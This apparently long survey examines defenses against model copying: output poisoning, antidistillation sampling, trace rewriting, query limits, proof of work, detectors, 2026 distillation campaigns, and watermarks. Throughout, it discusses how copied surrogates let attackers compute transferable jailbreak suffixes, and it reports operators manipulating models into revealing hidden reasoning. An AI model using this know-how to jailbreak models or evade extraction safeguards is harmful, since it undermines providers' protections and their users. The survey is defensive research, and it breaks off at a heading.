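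When the target was a flower classifier, the copy reached only 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under prediction poisoning. Both defenses lowered the target's accuracy for honest users from 98.2% to about 91%. Kariyappa and Qureshi also report reducing the copy's accuracy by up to 40% while lowering the target's by less than 0.5%.

They attribute the advantage partly to how much the altered answers still reveal. Prediction poisoning mixes the true answer with a false one, so the result remains correlated with the truth. On digits and flowers, copies were still about 50% accurate when the poisoning was strong enough to reduce the target's accuracy for honest users to nearly zero. Adaptive misinformation replaces the true answer entirely with a false one, from which the copier learns nothing. The advantage depends on copiers lacking images like those the target was trained on.

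### Steering the copy

Gradient redirection, from Mazeika and colleagues, lets the owner choose where to push the copy's weights. If *z* is the chosen direction, the method solves

$$\max_{\tilde y}\;(G^{\mathsf T}\tilde y)\cdot z \;=\; \max_{\tilde y}\;\tilde y\cdot(Gz) \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_k|\tilde y_k-y_k|\le\varepsilon$$

where $\tilde y$ must again be a list of probabilities. Each class has a value, its entry in *Gz*, which measures how far training on that class would push the copy in the chosen direction. The best answer comes from moving probability away from the classes with the lowest values and giving it all to the class with the highest.

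Suppose the true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the values are 1, 3 and −2, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.4. The method can add 0.2 to the second class by taking 0.1 from each of the other two. The altered probabilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the top label is still correct, but the push in the chosen direction has grown from 1.1 to 1.8.

Prediction poisoning needs a separate gradient calculation for every class. Mazeika and colleagues found a way to calculate all the values together, using roughly as much computation as running the stand-in network three more times. They also push in the same direction on every query, because pushes in different directions can cancel out.

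They compared the methods at settings that affected honest users equally, measured by how many percentage points the target's own error rate rose. The copier had photographs of the same subjects as the target's training data. The table gives the copy's accuracy in percent.

| Target, and cost to honest users | No defense | Adaptive misinformation | Prediction poisoning | Gradient redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
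| 10 classes, 1 point | 91.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 | 83.6 |
| 10 classes, 5 points | 91.0 | 83.7 | 77.4 | 76.6 |
| 100 classes, 1 point | 64.5 | 61.8 | 57.0 | 56.6 |
| 100 classes, 5 points | 64.5 | 53.4 | 50.8 | 47.0 |
| 200 bird species, 1 point | 59.7 | 46.2 | 50.4 | 45.9 |
| 200 bird species, 5 points | 59.7 | 33.2 | 44.0 | 39.3 |

Gradient redirection did best in most tests, but the tests favored it because Mazeika and colleagues trained their stand-in network on the copier's queries. An owner would first have to pick those queries out from everyone else's. Adaptive misinformation did best at protecting a bird classifier when the copier had only unrelated photographs. With a loss of 1 point, it cut the copy's accuracy from 58.7% to 35.3%, compared with 42.1% for gradient redirection.

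Most of the effects are modest when the defense gives up 1 point of accuracy. With ten classes, even the best method lowered the copy's accuracy by only 7.4 points. That might hardly matter to someone using the copy to compute attacks, since a larger gap in accuracy made little difference to Papernot and colleagues' attacks on digit classifiers.

The harm to honest users also depends on how one measures it. The deceptive perturbations that preserve the top label seem almost harmless if these users care only about labels. But Mazeika and colleagues found that the perturbations distort the probabilities so much that users who need the probabilities would find them of little use.

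### What happened to attacks on a translator

*Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* adapts prediction poisoning to text and measures transfer as well as the copy's quality. A translation service returns a sentence without probabilities, so the owner has to choose a different sentence. For each request, the defense of Wallace, Stern and Song works as follows:

1. The target produces its usual translation and 100 alternatives, using five ways of searching or sampling.
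2. The defense discards alternatives that differ too much from the usual translation. It measures the similarity with BLEU, and the owner sets the minimum score.
3. It calculates the training gradient that each remaining sentence would give, averaged over ten saved versions of a stand-in model.
4. It returns the sentence whose gradient points furthest from that of the usual translation. If no alternative is similar enough, or the angle is smaller than average, it returns the usual translation.

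The changes are often slight, such as replacing "places" with "sites" or adding the word "some."

The researchers tested the defense on a German-to-English translator they had trained. The copier used the same type of network and the same source sentences as the target. The researchers then used each copy to compute nonsense inputs, starting from 400 sentences, and tried the successful ones on the target.

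| Minimum similarity to the usual translation | Similarity of copy and target (BLEU) | Transfer rate | Share of the gain from imitation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 69.7 | 38.0% | – |
| 90 | 63.9 | 32.5% | 21% |
| 80 | 57.8 | 29.5% | 32% |
| 70 | 53.5 | 27.0% | 42% |

The last column uses a baseline of 11.5%, the transfer rate between two models that the researchers trained on separate halves of the data. For the strongest setting,

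$$R=\frac{38-27}{38-11.5}=\frac{11}{26.5}\approx 42\%$$

The defense stopped 29% of the attacks that transferred from the undefended copy. A perfect defense would have stopped 70%, so this one removed less than half of the increase in transferred attacks that imitation had caused.

The estimate is imprecise. If each transfer rate came from about 400 attacks, sampling error alone would allow a true value of *R* from roughly 20% to 60%. The 5.5-point drop at the mildest setting is only about 1.6 standard errors and could be due to chance.

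Wallace, Stern and Song call their baseline very rough. Its two models were trained on non-overlapping halves of the data, whereas the copy was trained on all of the target's source sentences. A surrogate trained on those sentences with human translations might have transferred better. If its transfer rate had been 20%, the same defense would have removed 61% of a smaller gain, but just as many attacks would still have transferred to the target.

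At one setting, the defense lowered the target's own quality from 34.6 to 33.8 BLEU and the copy's from 34.5 to 32.7. Simply using a worse translator would hurt both equally, so the benefit of the defense was the extra drop of about 1 point in the copy's score. Minimum scores below 70 harmed the target's translations too much to be worth testing. Producing the alternatives and calculating their gradients also takes far more computation than translating the sentence once, even if the work runs in parallel.

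The similarity scores are another reason not to judge a defense by fidelity alone. Two models trained independently on the same data had a similarity of 62.1. At the two stronger settings, the copy was less similar to the target than that, yet attacks transferred more than twice as often as in the baseline. The comparison isn't exact, because the baseline pair shared no data. But making the copy's wording differ from the target's clearly didn't remove most of their shared weaknesses.

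### Copiers who repair the answers

The copiers in the translation test trained on the altered sentences as received, but an adaptive attacker would try to recover the originals. If a defense adds fresh random noise to every answer, the attacker can repeat each query and average the answers. Averaging *m* independent answers reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt m$, so 100 repetitions reduce it to a tenth. Averaging does not help if the same query always gets the same altered answer, as happens in prediction poisoning with a fixed stand-in network.

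Orekondy and colleagues attacked their own defense by repeating queries, with and without small changes to the image, and by varying the copy's network design and training method. The most effective attack was to discard the probabilities and keep only the top label. Even then, on ten classes of photographs, the copy was 9 percentage points less accurate than it would have been without the defense, because some of the labels were wrong.

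Mazeika and colleagues tested label-only copying against gradient redirection. Using only labels made the copy worse when the alterations were mild, because the copier lost useful probabilities, but helped preserve the copy's accuracy when the alterations were more aggressive. A copier who can estimate the defense's strength could decide whether to use only labels.

Kariyappa and Qureshi acknowledge that someone copying a model protected by adaptive misinformation could use the confidence of each answer to guess which ones are genuine, and train only on those. They suggest adjusting the probabilities so that genuine and false answers look equally confident. They also expect the copier to need far more queries, because only a small fraction of the answers would be genuine. This is less of an obstacle to a copier who has suitable images. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested neither the filtering nor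 the adjustment.

A more general attack is to train a model that turns altered answers back into the originals. An attacker who knows the defense can generate training examples by applying it to their own model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) consider attacks of this type, D-DAE and pBayes, the greatest threat to their defense, *QUEEN*. QUEEN tracks how much of each class a user's queries have covered and, past a threshold, returns answers designed to reverse the copy's training. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which defense the owner uses, which is sensible for any method that depends on misleading people.

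Recovering an original sentence after it has been altered would be harder than recovering a list of probabilities, because a text has many acceptable translations. But someone copying the model may not need the exact original, since any good translation can help train a useful translator. However, only the target's own choices carry information about its particular weaknesses.

### Poisoned reasoning

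Recent language models often write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. Traces are useful for training because they show how to reach an answer. They are also long, so the model's owner has many words to alter.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes how the target chooses each word. The owner uses a smaller model, the proxy student, to stand in for the copy. Let $p(v)$ be the target's probability for the next token *v*, $q(v)$ the proxy's probability for the same token, and $\ell$ the proxy's loss on some task that the owner wants to protect. The target then samples from

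$$\tilde p(v)\;\propto\; p(v)\,e^{\lambda\Delta(v)}, \qquad \Delta(v)=\nabla \ell\cdot\nabla\log q(v)$$

where both gradients are with respect to the proxy's weights. Training the proxy on *v* would move its weights along $\nabla\log q(v)$, so $\Delta(v)$ estimates how much that training would increase its loss on the task. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defense. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the less likely one would harm the student enough to double its weight. The target would then choose that token 57% of the time.

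Altering outputs can make the target's reasoning traces harder to read. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that the accuracy of the final answers therefore doesn't fully measure how much the change harms honest users, who may also rely on the reasoning. The target could still reach the right answer through steps that nobody can follow.

An owner can also let the target finish its reasoning and then rewrite it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), students trained on rewritten traces scored about 10%, close to random guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. The amount of rewriting seems to matter. Replacing 30 individual tokens had little effect, while the paper's other approach changed more than 100 tokens on average in tests on arithmetic problems.

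Larger changes are easier to notice, and a copier who notices them can discard the affected traces. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) treats this as a game between the defender and the copier, and tries to alter only a few influential parts of each trace. This also keeps most of the reasoning coherent for honest readers.

A copier can respond with reinforcement learning, in which the student practices on problems and receives a reward for good results. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this against antidistillation sampling at three strengths, with a small Qwen model learning from the traces of another three times its size. The paper argues that this training easily breaks such defenses. A student that can learn from its own attempts doesn't need undamaged traces to recover its ability.

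### Hidden and summarized reasoning

Most companies with reasoning models take a simpler approach and don't show the full reasoning traces, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google probably began hiding Gemini's reasoning because it feared distillation. Users may still see a summary.

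OpenAI found that student models trained on exact traces of coding and defensive security work outperformed those trained on high-level summaries, according to O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. The advantage remained after a small amount of reinforcement learning. Providing only summaries therefore withholds something useful from a copier, at least for this type of work. How much it withholds is unsettled, and *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* notes that studies comparing distillation with reinforcement learning have produced conflicting results about what improves a student's reasoning.

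Hiding the traces protects them only if the model doesn't reveal them some other way. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who, starting in early July 2026, got the company's models to reproduce protected reasoning. O'Shei reports that in a later internal test of one such method, attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

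Altering or withholding outputs harms honest users. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Safeguards against extraction can also block legitimate work. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but that customers may have to pay for a blocked request even when they receive no answer.

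### Why a less capable copy can still be a good surrogate

All these methods aim to make a copy less capable, but a transfer attack depends on how closely the copy's input gradients align with the target's. These gradients show how a model's answer changes with its input. Prediction poisoning and related methods interfere with a different gradient, which the copier uses to adjust the copy's weights. Disturbing the training usually changes the finished copy, but its input gradients may still point the same way as the target's.

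An extreme example makes this clear. Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes, and its owner mixes every answer with a fixed false one that puts all the probability on "cat":

$$y'(x)=0.4\,y(x)+0.6\,e_{\text{cat}}$$

A copy that learned these answers perfectly would call every image a cat, so its accuracy would be 10%, no better than guessing. But the false part doesn't depend on the image, so for every class *k*,

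$$\nabla_x\, y'_k(x)=0.4\,\nabla_x\, y_k(x)$$

The copy's gradients are shorter than the target's but point in the same direction. An attacker who followed them to lower the probability of the correct class would make the same changes to the image as someone with the target's weights. The attacker would only have to ignore the copy's labels when deciding whether an attack was ready. No owner could use this defense, because honest users would get the same useless label. Real defenses vary the false answer between inputs, which should disturb the gradients more. The example shows only that a copy's accuracy can collapse while its gradients stay aligned with the target's.

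Rewritten traces can ruin a student's performance on knowledge questions, but a gradient-optimized suffix depends instead on how the surrogate responds to a harmful request and what makes it begin to comply. A student that reasons badly could still share the target's weaknesses in handling such requests, especially since it usually starts as a public model that already has some of them.

Hiding the model's reasoning may matter even less, because an owner who hides or summarizes it still returns the final answers. A copier could therefore collect much the same data that Angell and colleagues used to improve transfer.

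Conversely, a defense might fail to protect a company's capabilities from copying but still keep some jailbreaks from transferring. Reinforcement learning may restore a student's ability to solve problems, but the student learns from its own attempts and gains no new information about the target. There is no obvious reason why this should make the two models' weaknesses more alike.

Adaptive misinformation, which gives false answers to queries outside the ordinary data, could also reduce alignment more than accuracy. In the linear example with two features, such queries were the ones that exposed a surrogate with the wrong gradient. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested the defense against a copier who uses artificially altered images, as Papernot and colleagues did to prepare attacks, but they measured only the copy's accuracy.

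Gradient redirection accepts any direction, so an owner who cared mainly about preventing jailbreaks from transferring could push the copy's weights toward values that turn its input gradients away from the target's. Mazeika and colleagues did something comparable when they steered a copy into giving a chosen answer to a secret image, although they could see the copy's weights throughout its training. With a real copier, the owner would have to rely on a stand-in for the copy, and with a chatbot the owner could steer the copy only through the choice of words in the chatbot's replies.

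## Limiting queries and detecting copiers

An owner can also leave the model's answers unchanged and try to keep copiers from collecting enough of them. The simplest method is a rate limit, which caps how many queries an account can send in a given time. A cap could work because a copy's capabilities depend partly on how many of the target's outputs the copier obtains, as the Frontier Model Forum points out.

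Rate limits work only if copiers need more answers than honest customers do and cannot easily open more accounts. Both conditions are doubtful for a chatbot. A company that runs its customer service on the model may send more queries than a copier, and a copier can spread queries over many accounts. Identity checks make extra accounts harder to open, but they fail if the copier can pose as a legitimate customer or buy access from someone else. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that copiers most often set up fraudulent accounts through the company's programs for education, security research and startups, where it has since tightened verification. Copiers also bought access from resellers.

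Other defenses look for signs of copying in the queries. Juuti and colleagues' detector, PRADA, measures the distances between a user's queries. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, explain that it relies on the assumption that these distances follow a bell curve for honest users, while a copier mixes real inputs with artificial ones that may lie unusually close together. It therefore doesn't work against copiers who send only real photographs. Another detector, VarDetect, relies on a copier's queries differing markedly from the data the target normally handles. That difference is plausible for a flower classifier, but people ask a chatbot about almost anything, so the ordinary instructions that Angell and colleagues used to train their surrogates would hardly stand out.

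### Charging for answers in computation

Dziedzic and colleagues propose requiring proof of work, meaning that a user's computer must spend time solving a puzzle for each answer. The puzzle uses a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any text into random-looking bits. The server sends a string of characters, and the user's computer must find an ending for it that makes the hash start with *k* zeros. The computer can find such an ending only by trial and error, which takes $2^k$ attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the work. The server can check the solution with a single calculation.

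To set *k*, the server estimates how much the user has learned about the model. The owner first trains a group of 50 or 250 classifiers on the target's training data and has them vote on each query. A query adds little to the user's total if the classifiers agree and more if the vote is close. The server then compares this total with the one expected from an honest user who had sent as many queries. The required computing time grows exponentially with the difference.

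The table shows how much longer it took to get the answers with the defense on, and how accurate the resulting copies were. The target models classified either handwritten digits or photographs of ten kinds of objects.

| Queries | Digits: time | Digits: copy's accuracy | Objects: time | Objects: copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images like the target's, as from an honest user | 1.1 times | 98.4% | 1.2 times | 65.7% |
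| Similar images, with extra unlabeled ones for training | 1.1 times | 99.5% | 1.2 times | 91.7% |
| A few similar images and altered versions of them | 1.2 times | 81.4% | 1.3 times | 30.5% |
| Unrelated photographs | 289 times | 98.7% | 161 times | 64.0% |
| Artificial inputs only | 19 times | 95.2% | 9 times | 87.2% |

The extra time required is long for copiers who lack suitable data but very short for those who have it. The copier who made the best copy of the object classifier spent only about as much extra time as an honest user would have.

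The third row matters most for transfer attacks because it shows the method Papernot and colleagues designed to build surrogates. The defense lengthened that method only from 74 to 91 seconds on digits, though it made it take nearly eight times as long on a third dataset, photographs of house numbers. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that these copies were much less accurate than others. But Papernot and colleagues' copy of MetaMind's digit classifier was about as accurate as the digit copy here, and most of the attacks computed on it succeeded.

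Even the largest slowdown in the table is about six hours of computing, which a serious attacker can easily manage. Attackers can also use faster computers or solve several puzzles at once.

Splitting the queries among fake accounts could further reduce the attacker's work. Dziedzic and colleagues reply that the attacker must still solve puzzles on every account. But because the difficulty grows exponentially with each account's excess over an honest user, spreading the excess across accounts greatly reduces the total work. For example, if each unit of excess doubled the work, one account with an excess of ten units would need 1,024 times the normal amount. Ten accounts with an excess of one unit each would need only twice the normal amount per account, or 20 times in total. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest preventing this by setting the difficulty for each query separately, but they leave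 that for future work.

The method would be hard to apply to a large language model. Training even 50 extra models to vote on queries would be extremely expensive, and the owner would need reliable knowledge of what honest users ask.

### What no query detector can do

Detectors that look only at queries also face a theoretical limit. An ideal detector would let honest users query the model freely while stopping anyone whose queries would let them reconstruct it. A theorem from 2023 shows that no efficient detector can do both for models that a reasonably small decision tree can compute, provided that a standard assumption in cryptography holds. (A decision tree is a flowchart of simple questions that ends in an answer.)

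The assumption is that a puzzle called learning parity with noise is hard. Someone secretly chooses certain positions in a string of bits. For many random strings, they tell you whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even, but some of their answers are wrong. If every answer were right, you could quickly find the positions by solving a set of equations. Cryptographers believe that no efficient method exists when some answers are wrong.

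Because of this difficulty, the copier in the proof can send queries that an efficient detector cannot tell apart from honest ones and still learn the model from the answers. The copier can choose its queries without seeing any earlier answers, so a detector cannot rely on spotting queries that respond to those answers.

The theorem concerns what a detector can guarantee, and it doesn't give anyone a practical way to copy a large language model. It also doesn't cover detectors that use evidence beyond the queries, such as payment details or network addresses. Anthropic relied heavily on such evidence when it investigated copying of its own models.

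### How many answers an attacker needs

Anthropic attributed three large campaigns to copy Claude to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The campaigns involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and mainly targeted Claude's abilities in reasoning, coding and using software tools. Someone who only wants a surrogate for computing jailbreaks may need far fewer exchanges. Angell and colleagues used 52,000 answers to make suffixes from their surrogates transfer better.

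The three campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account. The last column below uses that average to illustrate how many accounts each collection would need. The DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax figures are lower bounds, and each company may have used a quite different number of accounts.

| Collection | Answers or exchanges | Accounts at the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues' surrogate | 52,000 | 78 |
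| DeepSeek's campaign | 150,000 | 225 |
| Moonshot's campaign | 3.4 million | 5,100 |
| Wallace, Stern and Song's copy of a translator | 4.5 million | 6,750 |
| MiniMax's campaign | 13 million | 19,500 |

The average may greatly overstate the number of accounts needed. Anthropic found that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which means they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. At that rate, collecting 52,000 answers would take no more than about 15 accounts. A strict daily limit would slow copiers down but might not stop them. If each account were capped at 100 queries a day, one account would need 520 days, but 78 accounts would need only about a week.

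Counting exchanges is an imprecise way to compare these efforts, because one exchange may be a short reply or a long programming task. Interconnects calls quantity a crude measure of what copying achieves, since training on a teacher model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse. Angell and colleagues also imitated models much smaller than today's leading closed models, whose weaknesses may take more answers to reproduce.

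Queries used to train a surrogate for attacks might also be harder to notice. According to Anthropic, the typical signs of a copying campaign are a massive volume of queries in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that is especially valuable for training. A few tens of thousands of varied, harmless instructions would show these signs only weakly. The provider might still detect the copier if all the queries came from accounts that shared a payment method, as some of DeepSeek's did.

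### The campaigns and countermeasures of 2026

Copiers have had strong reasons to get around account limits. In one case, Anthropic found a reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing the copiers' queries with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes operations that automatically switched to another route when a provider blocked them. The advisory names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's report.

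The agencies recommend that companies monitor new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions whose usage is out of proportion to their price. They also want companies to compare evidence, because a campaign spread over several providers may look unremarkable to each one. Finally, they recommend subtly altering answers when a company suspects copying. But they report that some copiers check answer quality for signs of such countermeasures, so the alterations would have to work against the adaptive attackers described in the previous section.

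OpenAI and Anthropic have concentrated on protecting their models' reasoning. In September, OpenAI disclosed a campaign whose operators had extracted this reasoning by manipulating the models, without breaking the company's encryption or reaching stored conversations. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

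In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described a defense that combines model training, safeguards on individual requests, detection and enforcement. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, OpenAI sometimes bans thousands or tens of thousands of accounts a week and removes entire networks at once. OpenAI aims to make copiers get less data, more slowly and at a higher cost.

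In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), Anthropic estimated from early evidence that new methods had cut the data copiers harvested by 90 to 99%. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese summary of the post, Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack starting. Accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning also face stricter usage limits.

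Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains another of these changes. When a conversation continues, a developer's software sends Claude's earlier reasoning back to the company in encrypted form. Anthropic now checks that the rest of the conversation is unchanged, because copiers had altered it to make the model reveal the reasoning. The rule first applied to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, where Anthropic saw the most abuse, and covers every account on its newest models. On several models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it again, which makes it harder for banned copiers to continue from a new account.

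These measures also affect honest customers. Some developers who edit earlier parts of a conversation for legitimate reasons now have to change their software. Anthropic also gave up meaningful revenue by turning away copiers' paid traffic, which 许 reports amounted to trillions of tokens. The company warned that copiers could move to less protected models if other developers did not adopt similar defenses.

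A low error rate like that of Anthropic's classifiers doesn't by itself make it safe to ban people, because extraction attempts may be even rarer than errors. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are attempts and the classifier catches them all. If it also flags 0.1% of the rest, it will flag about 1,000 honest requests, ten times the number of real attempts. Repeated flags are better evidence, because at that error rate an honest user who sends 1,000 requests would expect one false flag and, if errors were independent, would have only about a 0.4% chance of five or more. In practice, though, errors will cluster among people whose legitimate work resembles copying.

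### Less copied reasoning and fewer jailbreaks

If the 90 to 99% reduction applied to the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report, between 160,000 and 1.6 million would remain, or about 3 to 31 times as many as the answers Angell and colleagues used. A defense could therefore seriously damage an industrial copying campaign and still leave enough data for an attack surrogate.

This calculation is only an illustration, and it is too favorable to the defense in one respect, because the reduction is in copied reasoning. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of extracted reasoning tokens was "10 to 100 times lower." Copiers could still collect final answers like those Angell and colleagues used, unless a ban or usage limit also stopped them.

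The calculation may be too pessimistic in another respect, because it assumes that one attacker gets all the remaining answers, although the total covers three companies. If the defense cut each copier's data by the same proportion, someone seeking 52,000 answers would get only 520 to 5,200. Even 5,200 might help an attacker, because Angell and colleagues found that most of the increase in similarity came early in training. But they didn't test how well suffixes transferred from a surrogate trained on so few answers.

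None of the published figures measures whether jailbreaks became less likely to transfer. Anthropic's main result concerns harvested data, and OpenAI's internal tests measured how often attempts to extract reasoning succeeded. Counts of banned accounts are even less informative, because copiers may replace the accounts quickly. Anthropic's February report doesn't mention transfer attacks.

The companies were worried about a different harm. Anthropic is concerned that copying produces highly capable models without proportionate safeguards, which people could use for cyberattacks or to create biological weapons. Someone with such a copy might not need to jailbreak Claude. The government advisory also stresses the threat to US technological leadership. Preventing these outcomes could be worthwhile even if it didn't protect Claude from jailbreaks.

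Limits would plausibly still weaken transfer attacks. They make a useful surrogate more expensive, which may deter attackers with little money, and they slow an attacker's response when the owner changes the model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it in less than 24 hours. A slower copier would rely on an outdated surrogate for longer.

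Suppose the owner of a closed model updates it every 60 days, and an attacker needs 52,000 new answers after each update to build a new surrogate. An attacker who can collect 10,000 answers a day would have the surrogate ready after about 5 days, and it would remain current for 55. If limits cut collection to 1,000 answers a day, the surrogate would be ready after 52 days and remain current for only 8. At 100 a day, the attacker could not finish it before the next update. Limits help less if successive versions of the model share most of their weaknesses, because an old surrogate may then work nearly as well as a new one.

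Monitoring can also hinder attackers who search for jailbreaks by querying the target directly, because they tend to send many similar queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* studies defenses that store recent queries and flag new ones that closely resemble them. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest users, who may reword a question several times. These defenses are less suited to catching someone who trains a surrogate on varied instructions, because those queries needn't resemble one another.

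Attackers who compute a jailbreak on a surrogate must still try it on the target. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, an owner who suspends the account after ten failed tries limits the attacker's overall chance to about 40%. An attacker with more accounts can continue, so this protection again depends on how hard accounts are to replace. It works equally well against jailbreaks computed on public models. So if successful jailbreaks became rarer after an owner tightened query limits, attackers may have had fewer tries, even if their surrogates were as good as before.

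## Watermarks and planted traces

The owner of a closed model can also allow copying but mark the model's answers so that copies can be recognized later. Marking could weaken jailbreaks if it made the copy a worse surrogate, or if finding the mark led the owner to act against the copier.

### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that readers can't see but someone with a secret key can test for. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu et al., 2025) describes a basic scheme called KGW. Before choosing each token, the model uses the key and the last few tokens to divide its vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then raises the scores of the green tokens to make them more likely. The lists usually change from one token to the next.

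To test a text, the owner recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. If the text has *T* tokens, *G* of them green, and the green list always holds a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

Suppose the green list holds 25% of the vocabulary. An unmarked text of 300 tokens would contain about 75 green ones, with a standard deviation of 7.5. If the owner counts 114, *z* is 39/7.5, or 5.2. An excess this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a million unmarked texts.

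Other schemes don't favor any tokens on average. A model normally uses random numbers to pick among likely words, and these schemes use the key and the preceding words instead. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude uses a version of one such scheme, Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Anthropic adopted to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Factual passages and code carry less of the mark because they often allow only one correct word choice.

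### How a copy inherits the mark

A model trained on watermarked text also learns the watermark's pattern. If certain tokens follow "the" unusually often in the training data, the copy will tend to choose them too. Pan and colleagues found that the effect of a copy's subject knowledge on its predictions varied with context, while the watermark shifted its choices after "the" in much the same way everywhere.

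The inherited signal can be weak, so the owner needs a lot of text from the suspected copy. If a copy chose green tokens 26% of the time instead of 25%, *z* would be only 0.4 after 300 tokens but about 5 after 50,000.

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) measured how much marked training data such a test needs. They had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 instructions with answers, then fine-tuned an older Llama model on various mixtures of marked and unmarked text. The table gives the p-value, the probability of seeing a signal at least this strong if the model had never trained on marked text.

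| What the owner kept | Owner can see the suspect's token probabilities | Owner can only read its replies |
|---|---|---|
| The answers given to the copier | Below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked data | Below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked data |
| None of those answers | Below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked data | Below 10⁻⁵ with 10% marked data |

Testing a model from its replies alone took about 10,000 queries. Sander and colleagues also had to ignore repeated token sequences and those already present in the prompt. Without these precautions, the test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰ even for a model that had never seen watermarked text, so an owner who skipped them could wrongly accuse a developer.

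A watermark rule is harder for a copy to learn when it depends on more of the preceding tokens, because each combination of tokens appears less often. With KGW lists based on two preceding tokens, Pan and colleagues got a p-value of about 10⁻²³ from a million tokens of the copy's text. With three preceding tokens, the p-value was 0.14, which is no evidence of copying. The SynthID-Text signal had already disappeared with two preceding tokens.

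*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) presents a more sensitive test. It calculates how the weights of a separate small model would have to change to make the suspect's replies more likely. It does the same for text that the target generated with its real key and with 999 decoy keys, and removes the changes that text from ordinary models would also cause. If the suspect is a copy, its result should resemble the real key's more than the decoys'. For an unrelated model, the real key would be the closest match in only one test in 1,000.

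At that level of strictness, the new test detected 79% of 1,200 models trained on marked mathematical reasoning when the watermark used its shortest window of preceding tokens, compared with 29% for Sander and colleagues' test. With the longest window, the figures were 45% and 1.3%. The new test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training data was marked. It also detected almost nothing when the researchers asked the copies about programming or general topics instead of mathematics, so an owner has to guess which skill the copier wanted.

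### Removing or imitating the mark

A copier can weaken the mark by paraphrasing the answers before training, or by estimating the preferences the copy inherited and canceling them when the copy generates text. Pan and colleagues tested both on a Llama model trained on 200,000 marked answers. With KGW lists based on one preceding token, 30,000 tokens from the untreated copy gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁷⁸. Ordinary paraphrasing raised it to 10⁻⁷, which is still strong evidence, and canceling raised it to 0.01.

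Paraphrasing also made the copy worse. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning, fell by 15% to 32% depending on the watermark. A watermark could therefore weaken a surrogate indirectly, if an attacker paraphrased the target's outputs to avoid detection. But canceling the mark changed the score by less than 5%, and an attacker who keeps the copy private has no reason to paraphrase or cancel the mark.

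Some copies may lose the watermark even if no one tries to remove it. When Pan and colleagues trained a model on equal amounts of text from two teachers with exactly opposite green lists, the p-value for detecting the watermark rose from about 10⁻²⁸ to 0.28. Opposite lists are an extreme case, but adding more teachers with random keys also weakened detection, and the copy performed about as well as before.

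Someone who can estimate the rule might also imitate the mark, for example by adding it to text that another developer will train on, which could make that developer's model look like a copy. Pan and colleagues tested only removing the mark. Developers may also train on marked text by accident, because people paid to write training data sometimes use chatbots, as Sander and colleagues point out. The test gives evidence about what a model learned from, but it doesn't establish who collected the data or why.

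### Planted traces

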